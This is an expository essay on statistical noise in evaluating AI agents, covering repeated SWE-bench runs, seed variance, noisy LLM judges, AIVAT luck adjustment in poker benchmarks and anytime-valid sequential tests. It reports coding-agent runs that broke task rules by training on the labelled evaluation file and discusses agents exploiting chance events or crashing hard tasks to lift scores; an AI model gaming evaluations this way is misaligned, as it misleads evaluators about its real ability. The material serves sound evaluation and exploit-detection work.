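Language models pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so an agent built on one can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this with three models, two *scaffolds* (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two randomness settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within each combination, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much noise, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

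Turning off the randomness did not help. At *temperature* zero, a model should always pick its most probable word, but rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences, which then grow. In one example, two such runs wrote the same first 93 tokens (word pieces). One then set out to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first looked in a single file and made a faulty change, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

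Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a true-or-false test is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more attempts can't reduce it. At the normal temperature, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half, but more attempts can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

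The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this *data noise* and the variation between attempts *prediction noise*, and warns that repeated runs on fixed questions show only prediction noise. One agent in the SWE-bench study averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. Ten runs reduce the standard error of the average to about 0.3 points. But if the 500 tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, the choice of tasks adds an error of about 1.8 points, which the ten runs do not reduce.

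When two models answer the same questions, much of the data noise cancels. Wang found that prediction noise was then usually larger than the remaining data noise, which makes averaging very effective. In one comparison of two training methods on SWE-bench, averaging each model's results over five successive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

Prediction noise is greatest on tasks that an agent can only just do. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. An evaluator with a limited budget can therefore learn more about an agent's average score by repeating borderline cases than by repeating cases the agent always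 passes.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in much greater depth. Coding agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They ran each of the six pairings of three agents and two language models 52 times. After excluding runs that broke the task's rules, they found that the standard deviation between identical runs was typically 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. With three runs of each, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling apart two agents that use the same language model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

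The test set already had a million flights, which left an error of only about 0.0005 in each predictor's score, so more test data would not have helped. But those flights were all from 2006, so the scores did not show how well the programs would do in another year. On flights from 2007, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting program.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file. These included the seven highest-scoring runs, so anyone choosing the best run would have chosen one that broke the rules. Removing the ten runs lowered the top score from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changed the differences between the pairings' averages, so the rule-breaking would not have been visible from those averages alone.

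### How much do training runs of language models differ?

Developers often test a change to a training recipe by training one model with it and one without. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks comparing ways to train models to reason in Greek before they retrained one of the models with only the random seed changed. Three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been interpreting. The usual error bar for a test of 1,000 questions, ±3.4 points, does not include this variation. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point effect about 40.

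Other studies found much smaller differences, so an evaluator can't safely use a σ_run measured in another project. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points across three runs of reinforcement learning. Those runs all started from the same partly trained model, which probably kept their scores close. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), the training runs differed by 0.3 points, no more than repeated tests of one model did. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which coding agents retrain small models, found differences of mostly 1 to 3 points, but up to 6.9 on one set of tasks.

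Three runs are also too few to estimate the standard deviation well. Even if the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true value extends from about half the measured value to six times it. The Greek results may not be normally distributed, since two runs nearly agreed and one collapsed. If a third of training runs fail this way, a team that trains three models has a 30% chance of seeing no failures.

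### Questions that come in groups

Test questions often share a source, as when several ask about the same passage of text. A model that misreads the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which add the products of deviations within each group to the usual variance:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄).

Here n is the number of questions, s_i and s_j are the scores on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. The extra terms roughly cancel if scores within a group are unrelated, while each group counts as a single question if its scores are always identical.

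The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, against 0.44 from the usual formula. The test was therefore only as informative as about 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the correction nearly doubled the standard error. Episodes from one training run are grouped in the same way, so pooling them gave an error of 0.9 points instead of 2.5.

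Error bars can also be misleading on very small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the normal approximation to calculate them when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions, and one of its examples has only 20. If a model answers all 20 correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. By the calculation behind the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

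### Noisy graders

Many evaluators use a language model to judge answers that a program can't check. Random variation in the judge's marks may be only a small part of the noise. *AgentLens* traced 60.5% of the variance in its overall score to formal verification, an automatic check of whether the agent had finished the task, and much less to the judge's marks. The judge's consistent mistakes are more dangerous than its random ones because, like an error in the baseline, they do not shrink with more trials.

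Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. An agent that is right half the time will pass 0.9 × 50% + 0.2 × 50% = 55% of the time, which looks like a 5-point edge over a 50% baseline. The judge also multiplies real differences by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so a true 2-point edge appears as 1.4 points. Near a 50% pass rate, detecting that edge takes about twice as many trials as with a perfect judge.

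An evaluator who knows the judge's two error rates can calculate the true pass rate with simple algebra. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate those rates from answers with trusted marks, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a correction that accounts for the uncertainty in the estimates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested several corrections on real data, using a random 10% of the answers to estimate the judge's errors. Without correction, the confidence intervals for some combinations of judge and model never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits of the data. The corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should, but were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Detecting an edge of a few points would require far more trusted marks or a more accurate judge.

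## Can luck be subtracted from the results?

An evaluator who can't run enough trials can try to reduce the noise instead, since halving the variance halves the number of trials needed. Much of the variance comes from chance events that the evaluator can see, such as the cards a player received or the tasks an agent drew. If the evaluator also knows how those events turn out on average, they can estimate how much the events helped the agent and subtract that amount from its results.

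### Control variates

Suppose an evaluator tests a coding agent on a random sample from a large pool of tasks, and already knows how often older models solve each one. The older models solve 60% of the whole pool but 63% of the sample, so the sample was slightly easy and the new agent's score is probably slightly too high. The evaluator can use the older models' pass rate as a *control variate*, a quantity with a known average that is subtracted from a result to remove part of its noise.

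Let X be the agent's result on a trial, W the control variate and ω its known average. The adjusted result is

X − c(W − ω),

where c is a constant. Because W − ω averages zero, the adjustment leaves the average of X unchanged for any c. The variance becomes

σ² + c²σ_W² − 2c Cov(X, W).

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best coefficient, c* = Cov(X, W)/σ_W², which is the slope of the regression line of X on W. With that coefficient, the variance is

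σ²(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between X and W. If c* is 0.8 in the coding example, the evaluator subtracts 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points from the agent's score.

| Correlation ρ | Share of variance left (1 − ρ²) | Trials for d = 0.01 (α = 5%, power 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 61,800 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 46,400 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 31,500 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 11,700 |
| 0.95 | 9.75% | 6,000 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 1,200 |

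A correlation of 0.95 reduces the number of trials needed about tenfold, but a correlation of 0.5, which many researchers would call strong, reduces it by only a quarter. A poor choice of c reduces the benefit, and a c more than twice the best value makes the result noisier than no adjustment. The evaluator can keep the adjusted average unbiased by estimating c from earlier data.

### Paired seeds and duplicate deals

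When the evaluator compares two agents, each can serve as the other's control variate. The evaluator gives both agents the same random seed, so that they face the same maps, cards or starting positions, and records the difference between their results. If each result has variance σ² and the two have correlation ρ, the difference has variance

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

The comparison then takes 12.4(1 − ρ)/d² pairs at the usual error rates. For d = 0.01, that is 124,000 pairs with no correlation, 61,800 with a correlation of 0.5 and 12,400 with a correlation of 0.9. When the correlation is above 0.5, a paired comparison takes fewer trials per agent than testing one agent against a known baseline.

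Giving two agents the same seed doesn't guarantee that their results will be highly correlated. If a program draws all its random numbers from one stream, one extra action by either agent shifts every later draw, and from then on the two agents face unrelated luck. The usual remedy is to tie each random number to a specific event, for example by shuffling the whole deck before the hand begins.

Card players call the same method *duplicate* play. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) used a version of it to test the program Pluribus. Two professionals, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. Brown and Sandholm then replayed each hand with a sixth copy in the human's seat and subtracted that copy's result from the human's. The sixth copy plays the same strategy as its opponents, so its expected result is zero and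 the subtraction doesn't bias the estimate. If the human and the copy played identically and both folded in the first round of betting, the hand counted as zero.

With this method and the luck adjustment described below, the two professionals together lost 3.3 *big blinds* per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. The big blind, the usual unit for poker results, is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Individually, Elias lost 4.0 with a standard error of 2.2 and Ferguson lost 2.5 with a standard error of 2.0, so Ferguson's results alone were weak evidence that he was at a disadvantage.

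### Luck-adjusted scoring, one hand at a time

Poker researchers had a strong reason to develop better adjustments for luck. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a match in which four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against the program Claudico. The professionals won by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge margin in poker, yet the result was only borderline statistically significant.

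A simple control variate, such as the strength of a player's first cards, misses the luck that comes later in the hand. The *advantage sum* corrects for every chance event in turn:

1. Before the match, the evaluator fixes a *value function* u, a rule that guesses how many chips the player will win from any situation.
2. At each chance event, the evaluator averages the guess over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
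3. The evaluator subtracts the guess for the outcome that occurred. The difference is the correction for that event.
4. The luck-adjusted score is the actual result plus all the corrections.

If outcome a has probability f(a) and the actual outcome is o, the correction is

Σ f(a)u(a) − u(o).

It is negative after good luck and positive after bad luck.

Burch and colleagues illustrate their method with a hand of Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game that researchers invented for experiments. The deck has six cards, two each of jack, queen and king. Both players put in one chip and receive a private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up one shared card, and a second round follows with bets of four chips. A player whose card matches the shared card wins. Otherwise the higher card wins.

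In this hand, player 1 has a queen and player 2 a king. Both check (decline to bet), and the shared card is a jack. Player 1 checks again, player 2 bets four chips, and player 1 calls, losing five chips in all.

We can quantify the luck with a crude value function for player 1. After the shared card is dealt, the estimate is +3 if player 1 has the better hand, −3 if player 1 has the worse hand and 0 for a tie. When only the private cards have been dealt, the estimate is the average over the four cards that could still appear. If player 1 holds a queen against a king, only the other queen would put player 1 ahead, so the estimate is (3 − 3 − 3 − 3)/4 = −1.5. Before the private cards are dealt, it is 0 by symmetry.

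| Chance event | Average guess before | Guess after | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cards: queen against king | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Shared card: jack | −1.5 | −3 | +1.5 |

The luck-adjusted score is −5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = −2. Player 1 lost five chips with cards that had an expected loss of three under the value function, and the remaining two chips reflect the betting. If the shared card had been the queen and player 1 had won five chips, the corrections would have been +1.5 and −4.5, and the adjusted score would have been +2. The adjustment reduces the difference between the two outcomes from ten chips to four.

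### Why bad guesses do not bias the score

Write ū for the average guess Σ f(a)u(a). Over all the possible outcomes of a chance event, the correction averages

Σ f(a)[ū − u(a)] = ū − ū = 0.

This holds for any value function, so even terrible guesses affect only the noise, not the average score. If the crude rule above used 30 instead of 3, the two corrections would be +15 each and the losing hand would score +25. Equally large corrections in the other direction would cancel these out over many hands, but the adjusted scores would be much noisier than the raw ones.

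The proof requires that the evaluator choose u without looking at the outcomes and that f contain the true probabilities, and either requirement can fail.

### From MIVAT to AIVAT

The advantage sum originally needed an expert to supply the value function. *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009) proposed MIVAT, a method that learns the function from past play. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that MIVAT cut the standard deviation by up to 62% in two-player poker with fixed bet sizes, but by only 23% in the no-limit game, where players may bet any amount. The same precision therefore takes up to 86% fewer hands in the fixed-bet game and 41% fewer in the no-limit game.

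MIVAT corrects only for the luck of the cards. Good poker players also randomise their actions, for example by bluffing with some hands only part of the time, and it is luck when a bluff happens to meet an opponent with a weak hand. Burch and colleagues' AIVAT adds two steps that use the known strategy of at least one player, usually a computer program.

The first step treats that player's random choices as chance events. Suppose player 1's strategy in the Leduc hand is to call the last bet 60% of the time and fold 40%, and the guesses are −3 after a call and −1 after a fold. The weighted average of the guesses is −2.2. Player 1 called, so the correction is −2.2 − (−3) = +0.8, which raises the adjusted score from −2 to −1.2.

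The second step averages over the private cards that the known player could have held. Player 2 couldn't see player 1's card, so they would have acted the same way whatever it was. Given the visible jack and player 2's king, player 1 might have held the other jack and won five chips, either queen and lost five, or the other king and tied. If player 1's strategy would have played all four cards identically, the starting point is (5 − 5 − 5 + 0)/4 = −1.25 instead of −5. If not, each card counts in proportion to the probability that the strategy would have played it that way. AIVAT also averages the corrections over the possible cards, so its final score for this hand would differ from the −1.2 above.

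Burch and colleagues tested the methods on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em played by a program against a copy of itself. The last column below applies the fixed-sample formula to an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, about what a strong professional earns.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand (big blinds) | Hands needed (α = 5%, power 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw winnings | 13.0 | 417,000 |
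| MIVAT | 10.6 | 280,000 |
| MIVAT with averaging over private cards | 8.0 | 160,000 |
| AIVAT | 4.0 | 40,000 |

AIVAT needed less than a tenth as many hands as raw winnings, the same reduction that a control variate with a correlation of 0.95 would give. It did so even with a crude value function that did not distinguish between most card combinations.

How much luck AIVAT removes depends on how well its guesses fit the players. In Leduc hold'em, when both players used the strategy that had produced the guesses, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation. When one of them called or raised at random, AIVAT removed between 48% and 75%, depending on whose strategies the evaluator knew.

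### Pluribus lost chips and still won

In the other Pluribus experiment, the program played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. Kim and Sandholm calculated that it lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands in raw winnings, with a standard error of 8.8. That result is compatible with a strong winner, a break-even player or a heavy loser. After adjusting the results with AIVAT, Brown and Sandholm found that Pluribus had won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5 and a one-sided p-value of 0.028.

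Brown and Sandholm estimate that the adjustment reduced variance about ninefold, so raw winnings would have needed some 90,000 hands, or more than a hundred days at the same pace, to be equally precise. The adjusted result is still less than two standard errors above zero, and a few large pots still affected it. The players played 13 more hands than planned, and including them would have raised the win rate from 4.8 to 5.1. Brown and Sandholm left those hands out, as a test with a fixed sample size requires.

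AIVAT could not do the same for the individual professionals because nobody knew the probabilities behind their decisions, so the noise from their bluffs remains in the score.

### Language models at the poker table

Researchers now use AIVAT to keep tests of language models affordable. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service in which an agent plays two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, one of the best poker programs in the world. Each model played 5,000 hands. After adjustment, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had lost 17.8 big blinds per 100 hands and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had lost 20.4. Before adjustment, both models appeared to beat the program, with GPT-5.4 winning 29 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.6 winning 21.

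In the published breakdown, averaging over the hands that the opposing program could have held reduced GPT-5.4's apparent win from 29.1 to 5.5. Subtracting another 9.6 for favourable cards and 13.8 for the program's random choices that favoured GPT-5.4 leaves about −17.8.

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used the same service to test whether expert-written rules help language models play poker. At each decision, the software describes the situation, retrieves the relevant advice and offers the model a short list of reasonable actions. With this help, GPT-5.5's loss fell from 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands to 5.7, with standard errors of 2.5 and 2.1. The improvement of 7.5 is about 2.3 times its standard error.

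Li and colleagues estimate that AIVAT reduced the variance about thirtyfold, making results from 5,000 hands as precise as raw winnings from 150,000. At $0.07 to $0.30 a hand, depending on the model, testing one model cost roughly $350 to $1,500. Reaching the same precision with raw winnings would have cost $10,500 to $45,000. With raw winnings from only 5,000 hands, the improvement for GPT-5.5 would have been less than half a standard error.

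Provost and colleagues, who built the service, claim only a tenfold reduction in the number of hands needed, which would make 5,000 hands as informative as 50,000 unadjusted ones. Their results are compatible with both figures. The typical gap between raw and adjusted scores implies very roughly a thirtyfold reduction for the nine strongest language models and an elevenfold reduction across all 19 agents. Some of the other agents, such as one that always bet everything, played nothing like the program, so the program's value estimates probably fitted them less well.

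### Choosing the value function after the match

Kim and Sandholm showed that tuning the value function on the same hands it is used to evaluate can go badly wrong. An evaluator might be tempted to do this by the proof that bad guesses cause no bias. Kim and Sandholm took the 10,000 hands from the Pluribus match and gave the value function a separate adjustable number for every situation that had come up or could have come up at a recorded chance event. They tuned those numbers to minimise the variance of the adjusted scores, an objective that White and Bowling had proposed for learning a value function.

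The variance fell, and all 14 players, Pluribus and the 13 professionals, appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands. Poker players consider a win rate of 10 immense. The result is also impossible, because every chip one player wins comes from another.

Next, they tuned the numbers to make a chosen player's result as statistically significant as possible. For every player, they used the same hands to produce one value function that "proved" the player was a winner and another that "proved" the player a loser. Every p-value was below 10⁻⁶⁰, and both of Pluribus's were below 10⁻¹³⁰⁰.

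In the Leduc hand, an evaluator who already knows that the shared card was the jack of hearts can set the guess for that card to −103 and leave the other three guesses unchanged. The average guess falls to −26.5, the correction for the shared card becomes −26.5 + 103 = +76.5, and player 1's five-chip loss turns into an adjusted win of 73 chips. If the evaluator had fixed the same guess in advance, hands with other shared cards would have balanced this gain, but an evaluator who chooses the guess afterwards can use it only in hands where it helps.

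Kim and Sandholm stress that the original Pluribus analysis didn't make this mistake and that they know of no study that did. To avoid it, they recommend finalizing the value function before seeing the evaluation data. When data are scarce, an evaluator can split the hands into ten parts and score each part with a value function learned from the other nine, as Kim and Sandholm did in their next experiment.

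### Giving uncertain guesses less weight

That experiment used a value function that also estimates its own uncertainty. The number of similar hands behind an estimate may range from hundreds for a common situation to almost none for a rare one. Kim and Sandholm calculated how the uncertainty in these estimates affects each hand's adjusted score, then weighted each hand by 1 divided by the resulting variance.

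On the Pluribus data, the weighting reduced the standard error from 9.9 to 7.5 big blinds per 100 hands, which cuts the number of hands needed by 43%. The saving is about 27% compared with the raw winnings, which had a standard error of 8.8. The raw winnings were less noisy than the unweighted version, whose value function had learned from only 1,000 hands at a time. Both versions were far less precise than the original AIVAT analysis, which had a standard error of 2.5, because Kim and Sandholm didn't have Pluribus's action probabilities and could correct only for the cards.

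Weighting can also introduce bias. If w is the weight and v the adjusted score, the bias in a large sample is Cov(w, v)/E[w], which is zero only if the weights and scores are uncorrelated. Kim and Sandholm estimated a bias of 0.3 big blinds per 100 hands for their main model. For two simpler models, they estimated a bias of 8.0, which was larger than the standard error of 7.4 and moved Pluribus's estimated result from −8.0 to about zero.

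They argue that a player is unlikely to manipulate the weights, since this would require predicting the evaluator's model's confidence in each situation. But an exploit could cause the same problem unintentionally. Exploits often lead to situations that ordinary play seldom reaches, where the value function's estimates are least certain. The weighting would then give less weight to the hands in which the exploit succeeded. An evaluator looking for exploits should therefore also report the unweighted average.

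### When the agent exploits chance itself

Luck adjustment can hide an exploit completely if the exploit works through the chance events, as in the coin bet. The natural value function there is exact, giving +1 after a winning flip and −1 after a losing one. For a fair coin, its average before the flip is 0, so the correction is 0 − 1 = −1 after a win and 0 + 1 = +1 after a loss. Adding the correction to the result gives an adjusted score of 0 on every bet, whatever the agent does.

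This is ideal for an honest agent, whose true edge is zero, because the adjusted score shows that after a single bet. Now suppose the agent can partly predict the coin and wins 50.5% of its bets. Its edge is 0.01, but its adjusted score is still always zero, with no noise to indicate uncertainty. An agent that predicted every flip would also score zero.

The proof fails here because the probabilities are wrong. The correction uses f(a), the probabilities that the evaluator assumes. If the true probabilities, given what the agent has chosen to do, are q(a), the correction averages

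Σ f(a)u(a) − Σ q(a)u(a).

For the predicted coin this is 0 − (0.505 − 0.495) = −0.01, which exactly cancels the edge. Burch and colleagues state that their method requires the probabilities of the chance events to be publicly known.

An agent can break that assumption without altering the coin. If it predicts the flips, heads still come up half the time and the coin passes any test of fairness. The only unusual thing is how often the flips match the agent's bets. Phil Ivey gained this kind of edge at punto banco by recognising card backs. A luck adjustment that assumed a random shuffle would have counted the good cards that followed his bets as luck, and his adjusted score would have been an ordinary customer's expected loss.

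In games with more decisions, adjusting for luck can make an agent that foresees the cards look incompetent. Suppose a poker player knows that the next card will complete a weak hand and calls a large bet to see it. The adjustment values the call by averaging over all the cards that might have come, so it counts the call as a mistake and the card as luck. Over many hands, the player would appear reckless and extremely lucky.

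AIVAT's averaging over private cards has a similar weakness. It assumes that the agent would have acted the same way whatever cards the opposing program held. An agent that can see those cards would act differently depending on what they are, so the averaging can hide part of its edge. MIVAT would keep this edge in the score, because the deal is honest and the agent uses the information only afterward.

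The same thing can happen in tests of coding agents. Suppose an agent can make hard tasks crash, and the evaluator drops crashed tasks from the results. The remaining tasks are easier than average, so the raw pass rate goes up. Adjusting for task difficulty removes most of that gain. The adjusted score is the better measure of how well the agent writes code, but only the raw score shows that the agent has benefited from a flaw.

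An evaluator should therefore keep both the raw and adjusted scores and test whether the difference between them averages zero, as it does if the assumed probabilities are right. This difference, raw minus adjusted, is the total luck that the method has subtracted.

| Raw score | Adjusted score | Gap between them | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above baseline | Above baseline | Within its usual noise | An edge in the agent's decisions, from skill or an exploit |
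| Above baseline | At or below baseline | Within its usual noise | Good luck |
| Above baseline | At or below baseline | Far above its usual noise | The agent predicts or influences the chance events, or the assumed probabilities are wrong |
| At or below baseline | Above baseline | Within its usual noise | An edge hidden by bad luck |

Pluribus belongs in the last row. Its gap was −11.8 big blinds per 100 hands. If the luck and the adjusted score were uncorrelated, the standard error of the gap was about 8.4, so the bad luck was 1.4 standard errors from zero. In the GTO Wizard results, GPT-5.4 had a larger gap of +47, but the typical gap among the 19 agents was about 26 in either direction, and two others had gaps of around 50, one lucky and one unlucky. The average gap was −1.7, close to the zero expected from fair dealing.

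Testing the gap takes many more trials than testing the adjusted score, because the gap contains the noise that the adjustment was meant to remove. In the coin bet, the gap is the raw winnings, so detecting an agent that correctly predicts 50.5% of the flips still takes about 61,800 bets.

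## Can an evaluator check the results continuously?

The sample-size formula assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance and looks at the total once. In practice, trials arrive one at a time and cost money, so an evaluator who sees an agent's winnings growing will want to act before the planned end. The fixed-sample test doesn't allow this, but some other tests do.

### How repeated looks raise the false alarm rate

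Suppose an evaluator plans 61,800 coin bets and will flag an agent whose total is more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero. Checking only at the end gives a 5% false alarm rate. If the evaluator also checks halfway, an agent with no edge has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold at each check and a 2% chance of exceeding it at both, so the false alarm rate rises to 8%. It is about 13% with five evenly spaced checks and about 17% with ten.

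The chance of a false positive keeps rising with more checks. By the *law of the iterated logarithm*, the total in a fair game keeps returning to values near σ√(2n ln ln n), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of σ√n. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, warn that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

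Clinical researchers often deal with this by planning their looks and raising the threshold. For ten evenly spaced looks, a threshold of about 2.27 standard deviations at each keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. But the evaluator then has to keep to the schedule, and can't add an eleventh look even if the tenth result was close to the threshold.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a test that allows a look after every trial. The evaluator keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratio, which for normal rewards is

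L = (Δ/σ²)(total − nΔ/2),

and stops as soon as L crosses either of two thresholds:

- flag the agent if L reaches ln(power/α);
- clear the agent if L falls to ln((1 − power)/(1 − α)).

For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the thresholds are ln 16 = 2.77 and ln 0.21 = −1.56. In the coin bet, the evaluator flags an agent whose total rises above 277 + n/200 and clears one whose total falls below −156 + n/200.

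The upper threshold works because every record that reaches it is at least 16 times as probable with the edge as without it. Those records have a combined probability of 80% with the edge, so their combined probability without it is at most 80%/16 = 5%. The same reasoning gives the lower threshold. Both thresholds are very slightly conservative because L usually overshoots them by a little.

The average length of the test is the average final value of L divided by its average change per bet. With the edge, L rises by an average of d²/2 = 0.00005 per bet. It ends at 2.77 in 80% of tests and at −1.56 in the other 20%, so its average final value is 1.91, and the test takes an average of 1.91/0.00005, or about 38,000, bets. Without the edge, L falls at the same average rate to an average final value of −1.34, which takes about 27,000 bets. The fixed test takes 61,800 bets in both cases.

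These are averages, and a single test can run much longer. About 16% of tests on agents with the edge and 9% of tests on agents without it would still be undecided after 61,800 bets. An evaluator with a hard limit on trials has to allow for an undecided result.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average, either with the edge or without it. The theorem applies only if the true edge is one of the two named in the hypotheses. If it is 0.005, halfway between them, L tends neither to rise nor to fall. At the error rates above, the test then takes about 43,000 bets on average and flags the agent 36% of the time. With both error rates at 0.1%, it takes about 477,000 bets on average at this edge, more than the 382,000 a fixed test needs.

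### The e-process as a gambler's wealth

In the coin bet, a win is 0.505/0.5 = 1.01 times as probable with the edge as without it, and a loss is 0.495/0.5 = 0.99 times as probable. The likelihood ratio therefore grows by 1% after every win and shrinks by 1% after every loss. The wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and stakes 1% of their current wealth on each of the agent's bets changes in exactly the same way.

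If the agent has no edge, the gambler is playing a fair game and has an expected wealth of one unit whenever they stop. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 units. If that happened more than 5% of the time, the expected wealth would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game. In general, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality (1939).

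An *e-process* is any running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, whatever rule the evaluator uses to stop. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reviews the theory and builds it on this betting game. The evaluator may look after every trial, stop when the money runs out, or continue after a near miss. The false alarm rate stays at or below α as long as they flag the agent only when the wealth reaches 1/α.

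The betting game also works when the rewards aren't normal or the evaluator doesn't know σ. If x is a reward measured from the baseline, the gambler can multiply their wealth by 1 + λx on each trial, where λ sets the size of the stake. The expected value of this factor is 1 whenever x averages zero, whatever its distribution. But the gambler must choose λ before seeing x, and must keep it small enough that the largest possible loss cannot take their wealth below zero.

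### Detection time and Kelly betting

How soon does the wealth reach 1/α if the agent does have an edge? For small stakes, ln(1 + λx) is close to λx − λ²x²/2. With a small edge Δ, its average is

λΔ − λ²σ²/2.

This is largest when λ = Δ/σ², where it equals Δ²/2σ². The wealth must grow by a factor of 1/α, so its logarithm must rise by ln(1/α). Dividing by the growth per trial gives the approximate detection time:

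n ≈ 2σ² ln(1/α)/Δ² = 2 ln(1/α)/d².

For the coin bet this is about 60,000 bets at α = 5% and 138,000 at α = 0.1%.

Gamblers know the stake Δ/σ² as the *Kelly bet*, after John Kelly, who showed in 1956 that maximising the average logarithm of wealth makes a fortune grow fastest in the long run. If a gambler has a real edge, this bet therefore also exposes it soonest. The growth rate, d²/2, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per trial, the same quantity that limits fixed-sample tests. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) derives the same leading term for likelihood-ratio tests in general. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves that, as α becomes small, no test that allows continuous checking can beat ln(1/α) divided by the divergence.

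The e-process takes an average of 60,000 bets to flag an agent with the edge, while the fixed test's 61,800 is the number of bets it needs to flag 80% of such agents. The e-process has no lower threshold, so it never clears anyone, and with the right stake it eventually flags every agent with the edge. Its average therefore includes some very slow cases. After 61,800 bets, it has flagged about 66% of agents with the edge, and it takes about 86,000 bets to reach 80%. An evaluator who wants to be able to stop at any time therefore needs roughly 40% more trials for the same power.

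### When the size of the edge is unknown

The Kelly bet depends on Δ, which the evaluator usually doesn't know. If the gambler stakes c times the Kelly bet, the wealth grows at c(2 − c) times the maximum rate. Half the Kelly bet still gives three-quarters of the maximum growth, double gives none, and more than double loses money even though the agent has an edge. It is therefore safer to guess Δ too low than too high. An evaluator who assumes an edge of 0.01 has only about a 55% chance of ever flagging an agent whose edge is 0.004, however long the test runs.

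With a *mixture* test, the evaluator doesn't have to guess. They divide the starting unit among several gamblers with different stakes and add up the gamblers' wealth, and the sum is still an e-process. Suppose five gamblers start with 0.2 units each and stake 0.25%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4% of their wealth. Their total reaches 20 once any one gambler has multiplied their share by 100. For an edge d of 0.01, this takes at most about 2 ln(100)/d², or 92,000 bets, on average. The same test detects an edge of 0.04 within about 6,000 bets and one of 0.004 within about 610,000.

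| Test of the coin bet at α = 5% | Power for an edge of 0.01 | Average bets with that edge | Average bets with no edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | 80% | 61,800 | 61,800 |
| Wald's test | 80% | 38,000 | 27,000 |
| One gambler staking 1% | 100% eventually | 60,000 | No end |
| Five gamblers staking 0.25% to 4% | 100% eventually | At most 92,000 | No end |

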